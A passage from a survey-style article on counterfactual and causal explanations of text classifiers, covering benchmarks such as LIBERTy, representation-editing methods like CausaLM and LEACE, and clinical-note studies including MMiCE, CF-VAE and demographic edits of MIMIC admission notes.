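They also propose a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness, under which a method may rank one concept's effect above another's only if it really is larger. They prove that methods using only correlations can fail this standard, while explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet it, provided the approximate texts get, on average, the same predictions as true counterfactuals would. A language model's edits may not meet that condition.

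Researchers must also decide what to hold fixed when they edit a text. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes to an online doctor about a severe cough and a sore throat. Severe coughing can make a throat sore. An edit that makes only the cough milder measures the cough's direct effect on the classifier, while one that also lets the throat improve measures its total effect. GPT-4 reliably left the throat unchanged when told to do so. When told that the cough could affect the throat, it made the throat clearly better in one of two published examples and barely changed it in the other.

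For an audit, the direct effect is usually more useful than the total effect because it shows how the classifier responds when one stated fact changes and the others stay the same. The total effect also depends on how symptoms influence each other in patients, which is a medical question.

### LIBERTy and its disease detection task

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human edits by generating both texts in each pair from a causal model that they wrote themselves. One of their three datasets is about disease detection. Its texts imitate posts on a medical forum, averaging about 310 words, and the classifier has to decide whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The causal model first picks a disease, which then influences seven symptoms: dizziness, light sensitivity, facial pain, weakness, fever, nasal congestion and headache. Each symptom is absent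 (0), mild (1) or strong (2). For a patient with migraine, the equation for headache is

headache = 0.7 + 0.3 · light sensitivity + 0.3 · congestion + noise

rounded to 0, 1 or 2. Suppose such a patient has strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise value of 0.3. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to a strong headache. To create the counterfactual without light sensitivity, one keeps the disease and the noise as they were and recalculates. The sum is now 1.0, so the headache becomes mild as well.

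GPT-4o then writes a post from each list of symptoms. Both posts use the same outline, taken from a real forum post, and the same invented details about the writer's job, hobbies and family. Toker and colleagues turn off the randomness in GPT-4o's output so that the two posts don't differ by chance. The disease dataset has 932 pairs. Human raters found that the texts conveyed all the intended symptoms, and rated the pairs 4.62 out of 5 for believability as an original and its counterfactual.

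The pairs still differ in more than the symptoms. In one published example, the only intended change is that a psychiatric technician no longer feels slightly weak. The second post leaves out her tiredness, but it also rewords the passages about her work and adds that she struggles to keep up with her niece and nephew, which a reader could take as a sign of weakness. The measured effect of removing weakness therefore includes the effect of these other changes.

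Toker and colleagues explained five classifiers, all from 2024 or earlier. Three were small models trained on the task (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen2.5 1.5B), and the other two, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, were prompted. The table gives the results for disease detection. "Ordering" is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability, so 1 is perfect. LEACE, which erases a concept inside the network, could run only on the three classifiers trained on the task, so the last two columns are averages over those three.

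| Method | Error, all five | Ordering, all five | Error, trained three | Ordering, trained three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Matching on predicted symptoms | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Edits written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| LEACE | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching worked better than written edits here, the opposite of the result for restaurant reviews. The three symptoms that most influenced the DeBERTa classifier were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness. Matching identified all three, while Gemini's edits ranked weakness first and missed facial pain.

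Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because the reference texts came from people doing the same editing task. In *LIBERTy*, the reference comes from a causal model that the editing model has no access to. This explains why Gemini might get the headache wrong after removing light sensitivity. But five of the seven symptoms don't affect the others, so editing only that symptom should be correct in those cases. Gemini's edits still had their largest errors on this dataset.

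Writing style may explain part of the gap, because GPT-4o wrote all the original posts, reference counterfactuals and posts available for matching, while Gemini wrote the edits. Matching may also have benefited from the similarity between its network and the classifiers. The error for matching was 0.18 when the classifier was also a DeBERTa trained on the task, but 0.46 for GPT-4o. The prompt made little difference in a test on job applications, where the one Toker and colleagues chose had an error of 0.57 and another had an error of 0.54.

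Even when the error in this benchmark is large, a written edit shows how the classifier responds to those two texts. But it may be a poor guide to what would happen if the patient had written the post without feeling weak.

Toker and colleagues also used the pairs to compare the classifiers. They report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 respond less to race, gender and age than the trained models do, probably because their developers trained them to. The figures only partly support this. In a dataset about violence against nurses, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any other classifier. It also responded least to general weakness in the disease data, so its low sensitivity isn't limited to demographic concepts.

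### CausaLM

Another approach keeps the text the same and changes what the network computes from it. A text classifier built on a model such as BERT first converts the text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes the class probabilities from that list. If the representation contained no information about confusion, the prediction couldn't depend on confusion.

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) alters a text's representation because language models at the time could rarely rewrite the text itself so that only one concept changed. In its example, a classifier labels the sentiment of a news commentary that describes Donald Trump with many strong adjectives, and the question is whether the politician or the adjectives led to the label. The two tend to occur together, so correlations can't separate their effects. Deleting Trump's name wouldn't remove him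 as a concept, because a classifier could probably still tell whom the text was about.

CausaLM has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the language model that the classifier is built on.
2. Attach a small detector that tries to recognize the concept from the copy's representation. Train the copy to make the detector fail.
3. Attach a second detector for a control concept, such as the adjectives, and train the copy to make this one succeed.
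4. Train a new classifier on the copy's representations and compare its predictions with the original classifier's.

During the second and third steps, the copy also continues its original training, which includes guessing hidden words, so that it doesn't forget language in general. The copy therefore minimizes

L_language + L_control − λ · L_concept

where each L is the error on one task and λ sets how hard the copy tries to forget. The minus sign rewards the copy for the detector's mistakes, while the detector itself keeps trying to reduce them.

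CausaLM can only remove a concept, so it can estimate what happens if a review no longer mentions the service, but not what happens if bad service becomes good. In the tests on restaurant reviews, it did worse than the simple baseline. Abraham and colleagues suspect that methods that use the original classifier have an advantage over CausaLM, which trains a new one. Lemberger and Saillenfest add that earlier research showed that this kind of adversarial training doesn't fully remove information about the concept.

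### Shifting the representation

Linear methods don't require further training of the language model. INLP, one of the two methods that matched the baseline on restaurant reviews, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction the classifier uses from the representation, and repeats. LEACE takes one step to remove all the information that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, and changes the rest of the representation as little as possible.

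Lemberger and Saillenfest extend this idea so that a concept can take a new value instead of disappearing. They split a text's representation x into two parts. The first, x∥, contains everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the concept, and the second, x⊥, contains the rest. To give the concept the value z, they keep x⊥ and replace x∥:

new x = (W(z) · x⊥ + b(z), x⊥)

W(z) and b(z) come from a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥, fitted only on texts in which the concept has the value z. The formula therefore estimates the usual x∥ for a text with this x⊥ and the new concept value.

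Suppose each part is a single number, the pneumonia patient's representation (x∥, x⊥) is (3, 2), and the classifier's score is 0.5 · x∥ + 0.3 · x⊥ − 1. Her score is then 1.1, a risk of 75%. If the regression on notes about alert patients is x∥ = 0.5 · x⊥ − 2, her new representation is (−1, 2), her score is −0.9, and her risk falls to 29%. Erasing the concept would instead set x∥ to 0 and give a risk of 40%, which describes neither a confused patient nor an alert one.

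Lemberger and Saillenfest first tested their altered representations on artificial sentences about people's moods, comparing them with versions of the sentences in which a program had swapped the person's gender or race. For gender, the classifier predicted the same mood from the altered representation as from the edited sentence 83% of the time. This fell to 72% when the training data linked women with joy, which let the classifier use gender as a shortcut. The results for race were similar. The method was therefore less accurate when the classifier could use a shortcut, which is when an auditor would most need it.

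The altered representations can also underestimate the average size of an effect. With the link between women and joy, the true edits changed the predicted probabilities by 0.225 on average, and the altered representations gave an estimate of 0.280. Without the link, the true edits changed the probabilities by 0.159, but the estimate was 0.013. Either the edited sentences differed in more than gender, or BERT's representations contain information about gender that a linear method can't find.

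On the restaurant reviews, the altered representations gave better estimates of the size of effects than the baseline (an error of 0.41 against 0.49) but slightly worse estimates of their direction (0.87 against 0.83). They also overestimated some average effects. For example, changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars with the human edits and by an estimated 2.02 with the altered representations.

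Altering the representation is most useful where editing the text is impractical. Lemberger and Saillenfest applied this method to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. Swapping "he" for "she" in a biography leaves many other clues to the person's gender, so they shifted the gender in the representation instead. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labeled correctly after the shift, 38% had originally been labeled as architects.

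### Chest pain

Jordan and Shetty (2025), in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*, used CausaLM to measure how much chest pain affects a classifier's diagnosis. Their data came from DDXPlus, a dataset of more than a million structured patient records with 49 possible diseases. They converted the records into dialogue, so the texts weren't doctors' notes. They marked a text as mentioning chest pain if it contained certain keywords, such as "chest".

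They trained a copy of BERT on 65,000 of these texts to forget chest pain, and added a layer that predicts the diseases. They then compared its average predictions for 15,000 test cases with those of an ordinary BERT classifier. The largest and smallest effects were:

| Disease | Estimated effect of chest pain |
|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.271 |
| Anemia | 0.208 |
| PSVT (a rapid heart rhythm) | 0.134 |
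| Myasthenia gravis (a muscle disease) | 0.121 |
| Cluster headache | 0.0017 |
| Bronchiolitis | 0.0001 |

CONEXP gave much smaller figures of 0.082 for bronchitis and 0.079 for PSVT. Jordan and Shetty consider CausaLM's figures a more reliable measure of causal influence and suggest they could reveal unknown links between symptoms and diseases.

The first reason to doubt this is that the copy may not have forgotten chest pain. If it had, the detector's error should have stayed high, but it fell from 0.627 to 0.53 over the training. That drop means the detector improved slightly, although Jordan and Shetty take it to mean that the detector didn't improve.

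They also left out the control concepts to keep the project simple. Chest pain often occurs with other symptoms, such as breathlessness. Without controls, the training can also remove information about those symptoms, so the estimated effect of chest pain may include their effects.

The effects in the table are presumably absolute sizes, because even the smallest is positive, yet each classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so chest pain can't raise the probability of some diseases without lowering that of others. A reader therefore can't tell whether chest pain made bronchitis more or less likely. The average change of 0.271 for bronchitis is also odd, since it would mean that one of the two classifiers gave bronchitis an average probability of at least 27% across all patients, although there were 49 diseases to choose from. The two classifiers were separate models with different training,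 so some of the difference may have nothing to do with chest pain. A third classifier, with the same additional training but no forgetting, would have shown how much.

Jordan and Shetty acknowledge that imperfect forgetting weakens their causal claims and that symptoms often occur together. Even a perfect version of their experiment would show only what the classifier had learned about chest pain, so it couldn't establish a new link between a symptom and a disease.

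### Choosing between edited texts and altered representations

If a note describes a man with prostate cancer, changing his sex in the text produces an impossible patient, and a classifier's response to the note is hard to interpret. Altering the representation instead avoids the need to write such a note, but the altered representation may be just as unlike anything the classifier has processed before, and researchers can't check this by reading it. Abraham and colleagues warn that interventions inside a network can produce implausible internal states unless researchers control them carefully.

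If erasing one component of the network's internal representation changes the prediction while the text stays the same, the classifier was using that component, which edited notes can't show. It is less certain what the component means. For a concept with two values, Lemberger and Saillenfest's x∥ lies along the line between the average representation of texts with the concept and the average of texts without it. If confused patients are usually older, the two averages also differ in age, so removing "confusion" also removes some information about age.

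The weak results for LEACE in *LIBERTy* are inconclusive about how well erasure works. Toker and colleagues say they used the network's last layer to determine what to erase but applied the erasure at the first layer, where the same direction may represent something else.

A clinician can read two versions of a note and object that the second is medically absurd, but can't read an altered representation in the same way. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) partly addresses this problem for models that write text. It describes a way to generate the sentence a model would have written if its internals had been altered, while keeping the randomness in its word choices fixed. People can then see what else the alteration changed. The method doesn't help with a classifier that outputs only a probability.

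Both approaches require someone to name the concept beforehand, and the methods that alter representations also need texts labeled for it. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a patient's confusion or race can measure the effect, but wouldn't think to test a concept they don't suspect, such as section headers. Word-level searches can reveal unsuspected concepts, as MiCE did with the numerical ratings in film reviews.

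## Finding prediction-changing edits in clinical text

A film review that combines a low rating with nothing but praise is odd, but someone might have written it. Clinical notes are less forgiving, because a doctor's statements about a patient have to fit together. Consider this invented note:

*58M, chest pain x 2 h. Denies SOB, fever or cough. PMH: T2DM. hs-TnT 412 ng/L (ref <14), up from 96 on arrival. ECG: ST depression V4–V6. Impression: NSTEMI. Given ASA, started heparin. Cath in AM.*

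A 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes has had chest pain for two hours but no shortness of breath (SOB). His troponin is about 30 times the upper limit of normal and rising, and his ECG is abnormal. The doctor has diagnosed an NSTEMI (a type of heart attack), given him aspirin (ASA) and the blood thinner heparin, and planned an examination of his coronary arteries for the morning.

Suppose a classifier gives a 94% probability that this man has had a heart attack. An editor looking for a small change replaces the troponin value of 412 with 9, which is normal. The note now describes 9 as "up from 96" and still contains "Impression: NSTEMI". An NSTEMI by definition involves a raised troponin, and without one doctors would probably diagnose the same presentation as unstable angina.

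An incomplete edit can also mislead people about the classifier. Suppose these were the results of four versions:

| Edit | Probability of a heart attack |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Both troponin values made normal | 90% |
| "NSTEMI" changed to "unstable angina" | 68% |
| Both changes | 27% |

Someone who tried only the troponin edit would probably conclude that the classifier ignores troponin, but the diagnosis was supplying the same information. The combined edit flips the prediction and is the only one in the table that a careful doctor could have written. The two contradictory versions are still worth running because they separate the effect of the laboratory value from that of the diagnosis. But the training data probably contain few notes like them, so the classifier may respond erratically.

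Small edits can go wrong in other ways. Deleting "Denies" gives the patient three new symptoms, since the word negates shortness of breath, fever and cough. Changing ng/L to ng/mL adds one letter and multiplies the troponin level by a thousand. Abbreviations are risky because the editor has to work out what they stand for. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate.

Treatments also reveal diagnoses. To make a note describe a patient with harmless chest pain, an editor must change the heparin and the planned procedure as well as the troponin, the ECG and the impression, because the treatments would otherwise still point to a heart problem. Together, these changes rewrite about half the note. The smallest edit that flips a prediction can therefore be very different from the smallest edit that produces a note a doctor might have written.

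Many clinical classifiers also assign several labels to the same note. A hospital's coding software might label this note for both heart attack and diabetes. An edit meant to explain the heart attack label should leave the diabetes label unchanged. Otherwise, it will be unclear which prediction the edit explains.

### MMiCE on Spanish radiology reports

The fullest direct test of such a search on clinical text comes from a master's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (Benoit Cea, 2026). It introduced MMiCE, which extends MiCE to other languages and to classifiers with several labels, and tested it on about 42,000 Spanish-language radiology reports from Chile. The classifier, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, predicted whether each report mentioned nodules (42% of the test reports), consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or other material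 (21%), or cysts (6%). Its F1 score was 0.87, where 1 would mean no missed findings and no false ones.

As in MiCE, an editor model fills in masked words to suit a target label, and the search is designed to mask as few words as possible. The editor was mT5-Small, a multilingual version of T5 with about 300 million parameters.

A film review classified as positive has an obvious alternative label, but a radiology report can mention nodules, a cyst, both or neither. MMiCE therefore works on one label at a time and targets its opposite, such as "no nodules" in place of "nodules". MiCE's method of choosing which words to hide is a problem here, because it ranks words by the size of the gradient and ignores its sign. If the probability of nodules is P, the probability of no nodules is 1 − P, so their gradients differ only in sign and MiCE would hide the same words whichever label was the target.

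MMiCE's "inverse" ranking keeps the signs and reverses them:

score of token i = −Σⱼ ∂P/∂xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the token's embedding. The search hides the tokens with the highest scores first. Suppose that in "nodule in right lung, no effusion", the sums before the sign is reversed are 0.9 for "nodule", 0.1 for "lung" and −0.4 for "no". The scores are then −0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, so MMiCE would hide "no" first and "nodule" last.

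That order is strange for an editor that is supposed to remove a nodule. It matches the text next to the formula, where Benoit Cea writes that the words most responsible for the label are masked last. But the discussion of the results contradicts this by describing the method as masking the words most responsible for the original label. The code Benoit Cea has published should show which ranking the experiments used.

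A positive sum also doesn't necessarily mean that the word supports the label. The sum gives the effect of raising every number in the word's embedding by the same small amount, which isn't the effect of removing the word.

Benoit Cea tested both rankings on 1,000 reports. The test also varied the language of the label given to the editor and the distance used to choose among successful edits:

| Label language | Distance | Flip rate, standard ranking | Flip rate, inverse ranking | Perplexity, standard ranking | Perplexity, inverse ranking |
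|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Levenshtein | 85.6% | 99.7% | 347 | 334 |
| English | Cosine | 98.2% | 99.7% | 340 | 335 |
| English | MAUVE | 99.7% | 99.0% | 353 | 336 |
| Spanish | Levenshtein | 97.3% | 98.5% | 364 | 310 |
| Spanish | Cosine | 98.5% | 99.3% | 347 | 347 |
| Spanish | MAUVE | 96.8% | 98.9% | 347 | 353 |

The inverse ranking had the higher flip rate in five of the six settings and averaged 99.2%, compared with 96.0% for the standard ranking. (The averages in the thesis's text are slightly lower and don't match its table.) About three-quarters of the gain comes from the first row. Benoit Cea ran each setting only once and did no significance tests, so the evidence that reversing the ranking helps in general is weak.

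The edits roughly doubled the average perplexity of the reports, which was originally 166. The same method raised perplexity much less in English film reviews, from 256 to between 311 and 338. Radiology reports use a narrow, repetitive vocabulary, so a small editor model's mistakes may stand out more.

Benoit Cea had hoped that a distance suited to the field would make the edits more fluent. MAUVE compares two collections of texts by converting each text into an embedding, grouping similar embeddings and measuring how differently the two collections are distributed across the groups. An edit that departs from the language of radiology should therefore score badly. On these reports, average perplexity was higher with MAUVE (349) than with cosine similarity between embeddings (342) or ordinary Levenshtein distance (339). Benoit Cea suspects that the embeddings don't cover medical terms well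 enough. The result may also be due to MAUVE being designed to compare whole collections, since a single edited report contains little information about a distribution.

Differences this small may not be meaningful. One setting had an average perplexity of 123 in a trial on 100 reports and 334 on the full 1,000. An average that nearly triples with a larger sample probably depends on a few extreme texts, although Benoit Cea presents the two runs as a sign of stability because the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

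The high flip rates are also less impressive because MMiCE can test up to 540 candidate texts for each report. The published radiology results don't include the size of the edits or whether the other two labels stayed the same, so a flip rate of 99.7% could come from precise edits or from extensive rewriting.

### A report that describes nodules before and after the edit

A successful flip can start from a prediction that appears to conflict with the report, as in Benoit Cea's printed example from the radiology data. The classifier predicted "no nodules" for the original report and "nodules" for the edited one, although the original describes several lung nodules. Those in the right upper lobe are stable in size and partly calcified, the left lower lobe has a calcified one that the radiologist calls benign, and another on the right looks like a lymph node. The radiologist adds that no suspicious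 lung nodules have appeared.

These passages, most of which cite image numbers, appear to come from the original report. The edits seem to be mostly elsewhere, and some produce words that don't exist in Spanish. For instance, *coronarios* ("coronary") seems to have become *costarios*, and a phrase about calcified plaques in the aorta now includes *malasticas*.

If the edits did leave the nodules alone, the classifier gave opposite answers about two reports that both describe nodules, so at least one answer was wrong. It seems to have missed the nodules in the original, perhaps because of the sentence about there being no suspicious ones. But if the people or software that labeled the training data counted only new or suspicious nodules, "no nodules" could be the right label for this patient, and the classifier's mistake would be its answer to the edited version.

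The example is evidence of problems in both the editor and the classifier. The editor wrote words that don't exist and changed passages unrelated to nodules, and the classifier changed its prediction about nodules after these edits. However, the example doesn't show which edit changed the prediction or which words the classifier had originally relied on.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) suggests how to use such an example. It studies models that assess computer programs, for instance by predicting whether a change will make a program slower. If the only counterfactual alters a command unrelated to speed, a programmer will see that both versions should get the same label. The paper treats a counterfactual that makes no sense to users as a strong hint that the model's prediction is wrong. The hint is weaker when the editor writes non-words, because noise might flip even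 a correct prediction if it is near the decision boundary.

A few more runs of the classifier could narrow down the cause. Correcting *costarios* and *malasticas* would show whether the misspellings mattered, and undoing the other edits would show which of them were necessary. Deleting every sentence about nodules from the original report would test whether those sentences affected the probability. A radiologist would also have to judge whether the edits make medical sense, and Benoit Cea acknowledges that this expert evaluation is needed.

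Working with whole clauses would at least prevent misspelled words. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) describes a procedure that divides a patient's account of symptoms into clauses, deletes one at a time and measures the drop in the probability of the correct disease:

ΔP = P(disease | full text) − P(disease | text without the clause)

When a deletion changes the diagnosis, the procedure also records the probability of the new diagnosis. The new diagnosis should be a disease that doctors would consider given the remaining symptoms. Deleting a minor complaint should change predicted probabilities by much less than one percentage point.

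These are sensible standards for a good diagnostic model, but the deletions can accurately show how a classifier behaves even if it doesn't meet them. The procedure deletes only one clause at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence, such as the troponin and the impression in the invented note. A note that doesn't mention shortness of breath also isn't equivalent to one in which the patient has it.

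### Changes proposed by language models

A language model with medical training might link a normal troponin to a different diagnosis. *Beyond Accuracy*, published in September 2026, tested how well six models propose clinical edits, using 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam dataset. After answering a question, each model had to make the smallest realistic edit to the case that would make a different answer correct, and then answer the edited version. The edit counted as valid if the model switched to that answer and an automatic judge rated the edit plausible and limited.

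Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, had the highest validity rate at 63.3%, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly. The other five models (GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, MiniMax M2.5 and OpenBioLLM 8B) averaged about 18%.

Some edits are much harder than others. In one published case, the question was how much heparin to give a man weighing 50 kg. MedGemma changed his weight to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. The edit worked because the answer depended directly on one number.

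The other case described a young man with what appears to be Crohn's disease, and the target answer was a finding more typical of ulcerative colitis. GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female, which did not change the answer. A successful edit would have had to change where the scan showed inflammation, and probably other findings too. But edits that changed many details failed the test as "too dramatic". The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's answer, so for some questions there may have been no small, coherent edit that would produce it.

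The low success rate therefore partly reflects the task. GPT-4o mini also made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgments, and no clinician checked them. Exam cases are tidier than real notes because exam writers choose each detail for a reason and rarely repeat it.

### Event sequences and vital signs

Plausibility is easier to define when a record isn't free text. *Style-transfer counterfactual explanations* (Wang, Samsten and colleagues, 2022) represents intensive-care patients' records as sequences of medical events. Its method, MedSeqCF, borrows a technique for rewriting text in another style while keeping its content, and treats the patient's outcome as the style. According to *Disputation*, Stockholm University's notice about Wang's doctoral thesis, the method incorporates additional medical knowledge.

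An editor that chooses events from a fixed list can't invent a word such as *costarios*. Developers can also write rules about the order of events, for example that doctors can't remove a breathing tube before inserting one. The result can still contain contradictions, such as a drug without any condition that would justify it, but a program can check for these more easily in a sequence of events than in a note.

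The title of the MedSeqCF paper refers to "mortality prevention", but changing the prediction from death to survival doesn't show that a different treatment would have saved the patient.

Some requirements for vital signs are simple inequalities. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, and diastolic blood pressure can't exceed systolic. *Explaining a machine learning decision to physicians via counterfactuals* (Nagesh, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that use 48 hours of measurements from MIMIC-III to predict whether a patient will need a ventilator, or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), within the next 24 hours. When the researchers applied DiCE to one patient, it produced a heart rate that fell from 60 to −60 and an oxygen saturation that fell from 98 to −98.

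Their own method, CF-VAE, trains an autoencoder to output a counterfactual version of each patient. It minimizes

|X − X′|² + KL + λ₁ · L_class + λ₂ · Σ|X − X′|

where X is the original record and X′ the counterfactual. The first term keeps the two records close. The KL term keeps the autoencoder's codes in a well-behaved region, so that decoding them tends to give typical patients. L_class is small when the classifier gives X′ the opposite prediction, and the last term favors changing only a few of the measurements. The classifier itself stays fixed throughout.

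Three physicians then rated ten counterfactuals from each method for each task, without knowing which method had produced them. They accepted a counterfactual if it was plausible and convinced them that such a patient would get the opposite prediction.

| Method | Flip rate, ventilator | Flip rate, vasopressor | Accepted, ventilator | Accepted, vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 100% | 100% | 40% | 23% |
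| REVISE | 25% | 19% | not rated | not rated |
| CF-VAE | 90% | 85% | 60% | 73% |

REVISE, an older method, searches an autoencoder's codes separately for each patient. CF-VAE flipped fewer predictions than DiCE, but the physicians accepted more of its counterfactuals. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from only 30 ratings. Simple limits on permitted values would also have prevented DiCE's negative heart rates, so the comparison may exaggerate the advantage of a trained editor.

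The physicians' standard also conflates whether a counterfactual agrees with medical practice and whether it shows what the classifier learned. Nagesh and colleagues call a counterfactual relevant if it changes measurements that matter for the treatment, such as blood pressure for a vasopressor. They criticize DiCE for changing heart rate and oxygen saturation instead. But if the classifier had learned to respond to heart rate and oxygen saturation, a counterfactual that changes them would be more informative for an audit, and physicians would reject it because it disagrees with medical practice.

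A time series can stay within physical limits and still be unrealistic. A blood pressure that jumps from 70 to 120 and back within a few minutes may violate none of those limits. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*, Chukwu (2025) therefore calls for changes that make sense over time.

Nagesh and colleagues suggest turning their counterfactuals into plain sentences, such as "The classifier would have predicted a ventilator if the patient's blood oxygen had been 80% and falling." This would explain the prediction in words without anyone having to edit a note. It works for their classifiers because the inputs are numbers, but a classifier that reads notes may respond to how a doctor describes low oxygen as well as to the value.

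### LIME on discharge summaries

Developers today are more likely to explain a prediction from a clinical note with LIME or SHAP than with a counterfactual search. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, discuss LIME and SHAP but test only LIME. They trained a classifier based on ModernBERT, a 2024 language model, to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median, using 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones.

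For 20 test summaries, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one after another. The first one or two deletions usually caused a sharp drop in the probability of the predicted class, while deletions after the third or fourth made little difference. LIME had therefore found words that mattered to the classifier, but a reader shown all ten would probably overestimate the importance of most of them.

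Many of the top words looked uninformative, including numbers, underscores and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". When Miok and colleagues filtered these out, more meaningful terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder) moved up the list. They note that filtering can also remove useful information. For example, "no" can reverse the meaning of a finding.

The underscores that replace names, dates and other private details in MIMIC-IV notes may also be informative, because a longer stay may well leave more of them in the summary. If the classifier had learned to use this as a shortcut, an explanation without the underscores would be more pleasant to read but less faithful.

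Miok and colleagues also wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and a raised troponin, and used LIME to produce 500 versions with random words removed. The classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%), including some with only about ten words left. Miok and colleagues consider it a basic flaw in LIME that its scores are based on the classifier's outputs for such fragments.

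The result is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the probability for the complete note, and there is little reason to expect a classifier trained only on kidney stone patients to handle a chest-pain note sensibly. It still suggests that a counterfactual search that can delete words freely may end at a fragment no doctor would write, and that the classifier's confidence won't reveal the problem.

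### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 US clinicians, 78% of them nurses, to compare explanations of a classifier that predicts death in hospital. The classifier used the admission notes that van Aken and colleagues had made from MIMIC-III. Counterfactuals were not among the explanations. The clinicians saw one example of each of these four:

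- Words highlighted by LIME.
- Words highlighted according to the classifier's attention weights, which control how much the network draws on each word.
- The three most similar patients in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- Reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians liked the written reasons best and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody put the attention weights first, and 21 people complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome. Some were especially bothered by highlights on words such as "of" and "with". Showing similar patients increased trust more than either kind of highlighting, but was the least popular choice for clinical use.

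These preferences don't show which explanations were faithful. UmlsBERT made the prediction, and GPT-4 then wrote its reasons from the note and the predicted outcome. The reasons therefore describe why a patient might die, which may differ from what UmlsBERT relied on. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to make sure they contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant, so the clinicians had little opportunity to notice a bad explanation.

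The comments give a better idea of what an explanation should contain. Clinicians asked for percentages or confidence levels, details such as high doses of drugs that support blood pressure, and links to evidence. One said that highlights save time but that written reasons would be more useful when there is less pressure. A counterfactual such as "with a blood pressure of 118/70, the estimated risk would be 44%" is short and contains a number and a clinical detail. Nobody in the study saw a counterfactual, so we don't know whether clinicians would prefer one.

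*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* included counterfactuals, alongside attributions and simple rules, but its cases were synthetic patients described by measurements over time, not by notes.

Hou and Wang's display of similar patients could easily provide counterfactuals by showing the most similar patient for whom the classifier made the opposite prediction. A doctor wrote that patient's note, so its diagnoses, treatments and test results would normally be consistent with each other. But as with TCE-SEARCH's fallback, the clinician would have to work out which of the many differences mattered.

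## Changing chosen facts in clinical notes

Researchers more often choose an edit in advance than search for one. For example, they might change the pneumonia patient's age from 81 to 50, leave the rest of her note as it is, and measure how much the predicted risk changes.

With preset edits, the original and edited notes differ in one known fact, so the tester doesn't have to work out which of many differences affected the prediction. The tester can make the same change in thousands of notes and can often say beforehand which way the prediction should move. The tester also doesn't choose edits for their effect on one classifier, as a search such as MMiCE does.

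Preset edits, like measurements of a concept's effect, test only what somebody thought to check. CheckList, a general method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), helps testers think of more things to check by going through the abilities a language system should have. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

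### Age, gender and ethnicity in admission notes

Changing chosen facts in clinical notes goes back to *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021). Van Aken and colleagues made several copies of the 9,829 test notes in the MIMIC-III admission-note dataset. For the "female" copy, a program edited the men's notes to describe women, including the pronouns, and left the women's notes unchanged. Other copies gave all patients the same age or the same ethnicity. Every copy describes the same patients, so a difference in the average prediction between copies must come from the edits.

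Van Aken and colleagues tested three classifiers that had the same BERT architecture and training notes and differed only in their pretraining texts. Their AUCs for predicting death were almost equal (0.826 for BioBERT, 0.840 for CORe and 0.843 for PubMedBERT) and didn't reveal how differently the classifiers responded to age. CORe's predicted risk rose with age much as the death rate did in the training data, while BioBERT's hardly changed until the note described the patient as over 90.

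The classifiers also seemed to treat ages as separate words. They gave patients aged 73 a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat than patients aged 74, which makes no medical sense. A counterfactual search could find a difference like this and return a one-year change in age as its explanation.

Describing patients as transgender lowered the average predicted risk of death in all three classifiers. In CORe, the average was 22.9% for patients described as transgender, compared with 23.9% for women and 24.5% for men. The training data contained only seven mentions of transgender patients, most of them fairly young, so the classifiers may underestimate the risk for older transgender patients.

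Notes seldom include a patient's ethnicity, so the program usually had to add it. Adding any of four ethnicities lowered the average predicted risk of death in all three classifiers, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Since all four had this effect, part of it may come from mentioning ethnicity at all. CORe and BioBERT also gave lower probabilities for many diagnoses when the patient was described as African American. This is more worrying, because doctors who relied on these predictions might order fewer tests for such patients.

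Van Aken and colleagues don't mark any of these responses as right or wrong. Each record shows only one course the patient's care could have taken, and the recorded diagnoses may be biased. The researchers leave it to medical professionals to decide which characteristics should count as risk factors.

### DeVisE

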